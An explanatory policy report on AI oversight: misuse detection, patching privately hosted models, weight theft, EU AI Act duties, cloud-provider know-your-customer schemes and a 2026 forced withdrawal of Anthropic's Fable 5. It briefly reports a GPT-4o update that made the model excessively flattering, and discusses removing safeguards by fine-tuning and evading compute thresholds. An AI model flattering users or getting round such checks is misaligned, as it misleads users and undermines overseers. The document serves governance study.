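The amount of undetected misuse depends on how often people misuse a model as well as how often someone catches them. In a hypothetical example, 50 of every million users of a public service misuse it and the supplier detects 60 percent of them, which leaves 20 undetected. Among a million users of privately hosted models, 10 misuse them and the customers detect 20 percent, which leaves eight undetected.

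In this example, private hosting has less hidden misuse than the public service even though its monitoring is much worse. If the same private users had the public service's monitoring, four cases would go unseen instead of eight, so private hosting does weaken oversight of those users. It doesn't follow that private hosting has more hidden misuse than public services. The comparison would also change if criminals moved to wherever monitoring was weakest.

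Researchers could measure detection by running the same simulated attack in each arrangement and recording who noticed and how long it took. Anthropic could also compare what it detected before and after June 2026 among customers who gave up zero data retention to use Fable, though these customers changed models at the same time. By April it had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, so it may already have some of the evidence.

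### Faults on machines the supplier cannot update

A supplier that hosts a model centrally can correct a fault for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, and users did not have to install anything.

Correcting a model on a customer's premises takes longer. Suppose the developer finds a prompt that makes the model reveal other employees' documents. The developer has to produce a new version or filter and deliver it to each site, where the customer tests and installs it. If half the remaining sites install the correction each month, 50 out of 400 will still run the faulty version after three months. An attacker who reads the developer's announcement will know what to try on those sites.

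The supplier may also take longer to discover the fault. It might notice the same strange answer in thousands of conversations on its own service. If it receives no information from customers' sites, it has to wait for someone to recognise the problem and report it. Even then, a hospital may be reluctant to send the patient records that would show what went wrong.

One advantage of slow updates is that a company that had fixed its model at an older, tested release would not have received the flattering version. Many customers would be sensible to delay changes to the model but install security corrections quickly. This is easiest when the supplier delivers the filter separately from the weights.

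Nobody can recall an open-weight model in this way. Its developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but does not know who downloaded the old one. The customer has to follow announcements about the model, the software that runs it and any classifier it uses. Cloud catalogues do not necessarily do this for the customer. Microsoft's Foundry offers open models from Hugging Face, a public library of models. Microsoft states that it has not evaluated these models and advises customers to do their own safety tests.

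### Theft of weights from customers' sites

Stolen weights can spread anywhere, whereas a faulty model on a customer's server may affect only that customer. Whoever steals them can run the model without the developer's filters, logs or account checks. This matters particularly for Fable, because its added safeguards protect the public only while Anthropic or a cloud provider controls how the model runs.

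Anthropic designs its weight security to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. According to rud.is, Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and it believes no leading developer can. It requires two people to approve access to weights and limits how quickly data can leave its systems. This limit is useful because the files are so large. At one megabyte a second, copying Ergo's 1.1 terabytes of weights would take almost 13 days. A speed limit would not stop someone from stealing the drives from a customer's building.

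The risk of theft also grows with the number of sites, because a thief needs to succeed at only one. If each of 100 sites had an independent 1 percent chance of a theft each year, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Real risks are not independent, since the same flaw could expose every site. Some private sites, such as a well-guarded bank, may also be safer than some data centres. Anthropic already faces a version of this problem in the cloud, where some of its computing providers are more secure than others. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it makes its models harder to misuse or copy in other ways.

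In January 2024 a Mistral model called Miqu appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older model, so the leak did limited harm to Mistral's business. A developer can limit its losses from leaks by sending only older or weaker models to customers' sites, but those customers then have to do without its best models.

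## Legal responsibility for a privately hosted model

When a privately hosted model harms someone, the company that trained it often can't see what happened, and the organisation that ran it may know little about how it was made. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, each one's duties depend mainly on what it does with the model, and much less on where the model runs.

The Act determines who must document, supervise and report, and whom the authorities can fine. A separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, determines who compensates an injured person, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation from the maker of a defective program without proving negligence.

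### Who has which duties

A general-purpose model, such as Claude or Gemini, can do many different tasks. Its provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The developer remains the provider when a customer hosts the model privately. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market.

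The provider of an AI system builds it on a model and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. An organisation that builds a system for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

The Act gives no separate role to a company that merely hosts another company's model. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer remains the provider. CERRE (2025) calls cloud and model platforms influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal for monitoring risk.

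The strictest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk ones, which include systems for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. For models, the strictest duties apply to those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps.

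| Role | Documentation | Logs | Human oversight | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Keeps one set for authorities and gives another to companies that build on the model | No specific duty | No specific duty | Tracks and reports them if the model has systemic risk |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Shows how the system meets the Act's requirements | Builds in automatic logging and keeps the logs it controls | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Reports them to the authorities |
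| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follows the provider's instructions | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Assigns competent staff | Informs the provider and the authorities |
| Mere host | Agrees in writing what help it will give, if its service is part of a high-risk system | No specific duty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

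*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### When fine-tuning makes someone a model provider

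A customer that fine-tunes a model could in principle become the provider of a new one. The Commission treats the customer as such only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

In an invented case, a hospital fine-tunes a model on 200,000 old emergency records so that it can sort arriving patients by urgency. The model has 70 billion weights, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token:

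1. The original training took 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. The hospital's records contain 1,000 tokens each, and the model goes through them three times, which makes 600 million tokens.
4. The fine-tuning takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (600 × 10⁶) = 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.004 percent of the original training.

To cross the threshold in one pass, the hospital would need about five billion records.

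If the hospital doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A developer's secrecy can therefore make the test much stricter for its customers. In this case the threshold would fall by a factor of 63, though the hospital's compute would still be less than a hundredth of it.

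A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

The compute threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of computing used is a poor guide to danger. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that compute thresholds leave out inference, although repeated attempts, longer reasoning and access to tools can all make a model more capable without further training. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards with far less computing than the threshold. The Commission could still treat someone who does this as a provider, because the threshold is only indicative, but it has given no comparable test for such cases.

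### The hospital's two options

Suppose the hospital first runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It is the provider of the triage system because it built the system and put it into use, and it is also the deployer. It therefore has to write the technical documentation, make sure nurses can overrule the system, and report serious incidents. If the system also counts as a medical device, the hospital has to follow the medical device rules.

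The hospital then builds the same tool on a proprietary model in a managed service. It uploads its records, the cloud provider runs the fine-tuning, and the hospital never holds the weights. Its legal role stays the same. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system through an API. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it made no technical change.

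| | Open-weight model on the hospital's servers | Proprietary model in a managed service |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the general-purpose model | Original developer | Original developer |
| Provider and deployer of the triage system | Hospital | Hospital |
| Information about training | Whatever the developer publishes | Documentation the developer must supply |
| Logs | All with the hospital | Divided between the hospital and the cloud provider |
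| Change of model version | The hospital decides | The cloud provider can retire the old version |

Responsibility for the fine-tuned model itself is less clear in the managed service. The Commission considers control over the weights a potentially important factor in deciding who modified a model, and the hospital does not control them. The uncertainty makes no practical difference here because the fine-tuning is far below the threshold.

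A privately owned hospital that starts using the tool before December 2027 avoids the high-risk duties until the tool's design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model could count as such a change, so a hospital using the managed service might lose its exemption when the supplier retires a version. A hospital running the model on its own servers could keep the exemption by never replacing the model, which gives it a bad reason to keep using an old one.

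The hospital might also become a provider without planning to. If it gives staff a privately hosted general assistant, a nurse may paste in two patients' symptoms and ask whom to treat first. Schnurr finds it unclear whether similar everyday uses, such as comparing job applicants, make an organisation the provider of a high-risk system. Many ordinary users would become providers if the threshold for being one were low, but setting it high would leave some risky uses with no provider.

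### Duties without the necessary information

Suppose the triage tool rates a woman having a heart attack as non-urgent, and she dies. The hospital finds that the model misread the unit in a blood test result. The fault was in the original model, so it could affect other hospitals.

If the model has systemic risk, its developer must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the developer can't see prompts on the hospital's servers, and usually can't see them in a managed service either. Deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the system's provider, which here is the hospital itself. The hospital must also inform the national authority, but the developer may not find out about the incident.

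With some exceptions, the AI Office directly supervises an AI system when the same company or group made both the system and the model. In the hospital's case, a national authority supervises the hospital and the AI Office supervises the developer. Each authority starts with only part of the evidence needed to connect the death with the fault in the model.

Schnurr identifies a similar gap for modifications. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and a provider with many API customers may be unable to monitor what they all do.

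The hospital also needs information from the model's developer about training data and limitations so that it can document its own system. Developers of proprietary models have to supply this information, but developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. A hospital that has all the weights of an open-source model may therefore know less about its training than a hospital that uses a proprietary model without access to the weights.

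Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials agreed in March 2026 to extend cooperation duties to model providers and penalise breaches. The final law requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help they will give. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The exemption for open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. Yet a developer that lets anyone download its weights may never learn that a hospital is using them, so it is hard to see how the two would sign an agreement.

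Sometimes only the hospital can see the whole problem. Schnurr imagines a hospital that uses AI from four vendors. One system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first vendor releases an update that makes its system more accurate but slightly changes what the ratings mean. The alarms may then become less reliable, although the alarm system itself has not changed. Each vendor may have met its duties for its own product.

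### What contracts can change

The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) proposes contract terms for dividing compliance work after fine-tuning. Such terms can get the hospital information and help, but they can't make someone else the provider of its triage system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* allows companies to reallocate duties by contract when one puts its name on another's high-risk system, but it includes no such allowance for a company that changes a system's purpose, as the hospital did.

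A supplier can limit its own obligations more easily. If it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, it doesn't have to help a customer that does so anyway. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this also releases the supplier from the separate duty to make a written agreement.

Published terms leave much of the work to customers. Under AWS's shared responsibility model, AWS is responsible for the buildings, machines and underlying software, while the customer is responsible for its own data, settings and permissions. OpenAI's special retention terms and Microsoft's terms for Hugging Face models, described earlier, also leave checks to the customer. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, leaves the most to customers because it provides the model "as is", without a warranty, and largely excludes liability for damage.

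The hospital would need more specific promises, such as six months' notice before a version is withdrawn and access to the logs from the time of an incident. The developer would benefit from a promise that the hospital will report faults in the model, with patients' details removed. A large hospital group might get such terms from a supplier, but nobody negotiates when a hospital downloads weights under a standard licence. A contract binds only those who sign it, so the dead woman's family could still sue the hospital whatever its supplier had promised.

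### Who should have final authority

The hospital is responsible for the triage system, but its suppliers decide much of what the system can do. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that such an organisation should have the final say over consequential actions by its AI. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

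Suppose an AI agent is about to send a client's documents to an outside law firm. The developer can block obviously dangerous requests, but it doesn't know whether that firm is an approved recipient or whether a manager has agreed. The organisation using the agent knows both and would have to answer for a mistake, so Wang would let it approve, delay or refuse the action.

Wang also promotes his own framework, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, which attaches a record of approvals and outcomes to each action. He rates control by deployers as strong on five of his six criteria, but he chose the criteria and the ratings are his own judgements. The point about local knowledge is convincing without the ratings. The claim about consequences is weaker, because the patient suffers most from a triage error, and the hospital suffers only to the extent that courts or regulators penalise it or its reputation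 is damaged.

This weakness becomes serious when the possible harm is catastrophic. Suppose a laboratory worth €20 million can earn an extra €1 million by removing a model's biological safeguards, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak that costs €50 billion. The expected harm is €5 million, five times the gain. But the laboratory can lose at most €20 million, so its own expected loss is only €2,000, and it will remove the safeguards if it considers only its own money.

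Wang accepts that developers may notice dangerous biological or hacking abilities before any customer could, and he calls strong developer authority over releasing such models "not only defensible but often necessary". So his disagreement with supporters of developer control is narrower than it first appears. Dario Amodei's proposals, which Wang treats as the clearest statement of the opposing view, concern testing models and blocking unsafe releases, and do not require Anthropic to approve a bank's payments.

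Developers also have commercial reasons to take risks, and outsiders can now check less of what they do. Wang cites a transparency index whose average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. These are good reasons for public authorities to set the rules on catastrophic risk and check that developers follow them, as the AI Act does in part through its systemic-risk duties.

A sensible division of responsibility would let developers restrict dangerous capabilities under public rules and let deployers decide on individual actions. This works best while the developer or a cloud provider controls the weights. A customer that holds usable weights can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so the developer of an open-weight model has to decide about catastrophic risk before publishing the weights.

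## Cloud providers as enforcers of AI rules

A customer that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and most customers rent chips from a cloud provider. Some researchers therefore want governments to enforce AI rules through cloud providers. They argue that market concentration makes this easier, because a regulator would struggle to monitor thousands of AI companies but could impose duties on a few providers that already bill those companies and can cut them off. Governments already use banks this way against money laundering.

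In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argue that four properties make computing power a useful means of governing AI. It is detectable, because large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre with a large power supply. It is excludable, because access to machines is much easier to restrict than access to data, algorithms or trained models. It is quantifiable, so officials can measure it and check reports about it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating several steps in making the chips.

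That last property concerns chip makers, and the cloud market is much less concentrated. The argument extends to cloud providers only if few of them can supply very large groups of connected chips. That was a safe assumption in 2024, but specialist clouds have grown quickly since.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for cloud providers. If a start-up rented 40,000 chips to train a model, for example, its provider would act as securer by protecting the buildings, machines and network so that nobody steals the weights. As record keeper, it would record who rented which chips and when. As verifier, it would check the start-up's identity and its statements about the training run. As enforcer, it would refuse, reduce or end access if the start-up broke the rules.

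| Role | What providers could do in 2024 | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Stop most opportunistic attackers, if customers also protected their own systems | Stop expert attackers with a state's resources |
| Record keeper | Keep detailed billing and usage records | Record customers' code and data, which they normally do not inspect |
| Verifier | Check identities, recognise very large training or inference jobs, estimate the computing used | Confirm which training data or safety tests a customer used |
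| Enforcer | Suspend an account | Block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data |

Enforcement is seriously limited when a provider rents out only chips, because it can suspend a customer but can't tell whether that customer is running a banned model. The provider of a managed service such as Bedrock knows which model is running and can remove it. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their proposal, which concerns customers who decide for themselves what to run.

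### What a provider can infer without reading content

A provider knows how many chips each customer has rented and for how long, because it has to send a bill. For the start-up, this is enough to estimate the largest model it could have trained:

1. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 40,000 of them could perform at most 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.
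3. Chips rarely run at full speed. At 34 percent, the rate that Heim and colleagues assume, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁶.

This exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. The start-up might have trained several smaller models instead, so the provider needs more evidence, some of which can come from power use and network traffic. During a large training run, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet, whereas a service that answers users exchanges data with them all day.

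Heim and colleagues cite research in which software was 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. If ten of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were reportable, software with even a 5 percent error rate would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 others.

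Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declarations with the measurements and investigate mismatches. A customer could disguise its training run by using the chips less efficiently, but this gets expensive when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

### Identity checks for the largest customers

Measurements are of little use if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt the identity checks that banks carry out. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

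1. The government sets a threshold for total computing, initially about the amount used to train the leading models, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider adds up each customer's chip hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. It checks their details against government registries.
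4. The customer explains what the computing is for, and the provider looks into anyone who will sublet it.
5. The provider reports customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, unexplained funding and large data flows to a country of concern.
6. The provider keeps records and watches for changes, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer that said it would only run inference. The government can order it to pause or end the service.

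Steps 2 and 3 should be easy in most cases, since an order this large usually goes through the provider's sales team. The scheme is also more flexible than export controls on chips, because a provider can end access to a rented chip at any time, while a government can't recall an exported one.

Banking history shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, but customers also became more evasive, with some splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

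A developer could split a training run between providers in the same way. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard, because each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above the amount used to train today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it with each one. They also suggest measuring the rate of computing use, which can reveal part of a large run before the total reaches the threshold.

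Their argument weakens if developers make up for less training with more inference. In Ansari's example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might then take only 10²⁴. The developer could use a single provider and stay well below the threshold.

### The US proposal and the rules that overtook it

The United States has been considering identity checks for foreign cloud customers since January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose them. The department asked for comments that September but issued no rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Biden's 2023 order extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. It also allowed the department to demand reports when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

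The department's proposed rule, published in January 2024, would also have let it restrict access for particular foreign customers or whole countries, according to the National Law Review. No final version appears to have followed, and VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 post from a company that sells identity checks, still describes the rule as a proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The basic identity checks come from Trump's 2021 order, so the department could probably still finalize that part.

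The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added similar checks to its chip rules. In January 2026 it issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers some chip exports to China. The Federal Register text requires the recipient to check its own customers' identities so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely.

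A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It aims to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting chips in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

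The rule adds up the computing in linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading one customer across several connected sites. It also covers chips already in place if the operator later takes on such customers. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Because the limit is based on capacity, the rule can apply to inference as well as training, with an exception for commercial recommendation systems.

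It does not cover data centres inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these data centres provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. Some of this capacity may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still has a 19.9 percent stake.

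Outside researchers estimate that ByteDance, a very large cloud customer, rents between 10,000 and 200,000 chips. The cloud providers have the exact figures. A 2024 proposal would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers using their American data centres.

The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Department of Commerce (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). This might help providers that want to report a customer but fear breaking a confidentiality promise, though it would do little to make providers report profitable customers they want to keep.

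### Inference, private machines and resold access

Misusing a model takes far less computing than training one. Suppose criminals rent chips, run Ergo on them and generate 100 million tokens of attack plans and code. Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, and each weight takes roughly two operations, so the job takes 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of the 2023 reporting threshold. Two servers with eight chips each could finish in about two hours, even at a tenth of their full speed.

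This job looks to the provider like thousands of harmless ones. A threshold low enough to catch it would extend the full identity checks to almost every business that rents AI chips. Egan and Heim limited their scheme to the development of advanced models and left inference for later work. Ansari points out that checks on inference would have to cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs, whereas training customers are few and sign large contracts.

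Ansari also rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 already use technology in commercial production. But none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the favourable ratings apply only if the model's host cooperates. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

Open-weight models weaken the premise that cloud providers can block access to a model, because a user whom one provider turns away can run the same weights on another's chips. If a compressed version runs on an ordinary computer, the user doesn't need a cloud provider.

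Size also matters for on-premises hardware, because large installations are easier to find. The start-up's 40,000 chips would draw about 28 megawatts at full power, before cooling, so the authorities could probably find them wherever they were. Two servers draw about 20 kilowatts and fit in a cupboard. A public register of chip sales, one of the measures Heim and colleagues discuss, would show who bought the servers but not what they were running. AWS can still enforce the rules on machines it operates in a customer's building, as long as they stay connected.

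Export controls add little here because they now apply mainly to chips. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce a US control on exporting certain model weights, and the November rule formally rescinded that control.

When access is resold, a provider may know its own customer but not the people that customer serves. A reseller with 500 clients might appear as one account with steady, ordinary use. The US proposal would have required foreign resellers to check identities too, which could work for companies that resell openly. But it would not expose an employee who secretly sells access to an employer's account or stop a thief who uses a customer's stolen key.

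Cloud providers are well placed to oversee large training runs and widely used services if these run on rented chips. Identity checks are a weak substitute for monitoring small-scale misuse.

### Public power in private hands

Even where cloud enforcement would work, it gives private companies powers that normally belong to the state. A provider can stop a customer's business in minutes, long before a court could hear the case. The hyperscalers also compete with some of the developers they would supervise. As record keeper, Google would learn when a rival was starting a large training run on its machines. As verifier, it would also have to check its own work on Gemini, while Amazon would check its partner Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that a closely tied provider and developer have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports.

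The duties could also protect the largest providers from competition. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a provider with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it, while one with $50 million spends 10 percent. Heim and colleagues expect this effect to be limited because only providers with very large clusters would have duties. Their argument is convincing if the threshold takes 40,000 chips to reach, but much less so if it takes about 760, which a small specialist cloud could easily exceed.

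A foreign developer may fear that American officials would use safety reports from cloud providers to learn its plans, and may move to a country with fewer rules. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that an American provider could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government instead of to the US government.

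Supporters of the scheme reply that the law can limit providers' duties and let officials check how they carry them out. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, most records would stay with the provider unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The provider could stop one job or reduce a customer's capacity instead of closing the account, and customers could appeal. Providers might need a licence, and officials would carry out spot checks on them. If the provider is also the developer, officials might have to inspect the data centre themselves.

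Studies of shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems support some of these limits. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that lasting arrangements tend to have monitors who answer to the users, penalties that match the offence and cheap, quick ways to settle disputes. A hyperscaler answers to its shareholders, so the comparison suggests that someone else should make the important decisions. The provider could supply the measurements while a public authority decided on suspensions, except in emergencies. This would reduce providers' power over customers, but audits and appeals would add to the costs that small providers find hardest to bear.

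### Whether easier switching would weaken enforcement

Competition authorities want customers to be able to switch providers easily, which could make suspensions less effective. A laboratory that AWS suspends for refusing to explain a large training run has a strong reason to cooperate if moving to Azure would take six months, but little reason if it would take a week.

But lock-in is a poor way to enforce rules. It hurts a hospital that AWS suspends by mistake as much as a customer that broke the rules, and it does not hurt criminals with stolen keys, who have nothing to move. Enforcement is weak in the laboratory's case because Microsoft may not know why the laboratory left AWS, and making the move more expensive would not change that.

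Heim and colleagues consider standardised reports across cloud providers crucial for catching developers that split their work among several of them. Competition law may restrict rival providers from sharing such information, so Egan and Heim ask the US competition authorities for guidance. They note that the authorities have already said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise competition concerns.

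To let providers share less information, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. If AWS and Google each listed customers using more than half the threshold, they would discover a developer using 60 percent of the threshold at each company, but neither would learn about the other's remaining customers.

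The same standards could make switching easier. If every provider accepted the same verified identity record, an honest customer could move without repeating the identity checks, and a small provider would not have to design its own. A shared list of suspended customers would be riskier, since one provider's mistake could shut a company out of every cloud. Such a list would need quick appeals and entries that expire.

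Competition policy conflicts with enforcement more directly when it increases the number of providers, because regulators have more companies to inspect and developers can split a training run among more of them. Free data transfers do not create new providers, although they may help small ones win customers. Regulators can partly adapt by basing duties on how much computing a provider supplies to a customer, regardless of the provider's size, as BIS has done for data centres abroad. A specialist cloud that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company then comes under the same rule as a hyperscaler, but BIS still has to identify the smaller provider.

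## The power to withdraw or restrict a deployed model

Export controls on chips mostly affect companies that want to start running a model. In June 2026 the US government used the same body of law to make Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using.

Operational control is the ability to stop, change or limit a model in use. Stopping means ending the service for one account or for everyone. Changing means replacing the weights, the filters or the settings. Limiting means keeping the model running but refusing certain users or tasks.

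A developer can stop a model on its own service and withhold new versions everywhere. It can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which has a more lasting effect because the restriction is copied with the weights. A cloud provider can remove a model from its catalogue or suspend an account. A customer can stop using a model, and a customer with usable weights can also change it. Governments can rarely withdraw or restrict a model directly, so they order one of these parties to do it. A German hospital that uses an American model in an American company's cloud therefore depends on decisions by the American government as well as the German one.

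### How customers lost Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable, according to media reports summarised by Fortune (2026). On 12 June hours of talks failed to persuade Anthropic. The government then phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

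A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic explained on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

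Bedrock's customers lost Fable as well, even though Anthropic cannot enter the AWS accounts that hold its models there. In a notice posted at 9:26 p.m. and copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", so customers who had chosen a European region lost access too. AWS revoked the access, but the decision came from the government through Anthropic. AWS also had a legal reason to comply, since US export law penalises companies that knowingly help others break it.

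GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, also suspended Fable in every version of its Copilot coding assistant on 12 June. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable's launch on 9 June but no suspension that month. Anthropic later named Google Cloud among the services where it had to restore access, so a Google customer who checked only the release notes would have found no explanation for the loss of access.

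The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and on Vercel, which resells access to many models through one gateway. The hyperscalers followed soon after. The model was the same, but Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Within three weeks, Anthropic had therefore stopped the model, changed its safeguards and limited some of its uses, exercising all three kinds of control.

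Other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so a company with a tested substitute could keep working. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised customers to record which substitute they used and to check whether their software vendors might still send requests to a suspended model. A customer that buys an AI tool from a software vendor may not know which model the tool calls.

The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The June letter treated it as one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked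 it.

### What Anthropic could change inside the Pentagon's systems

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned a model that the developer could not switch off. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible.

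In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He chose to exclude it.

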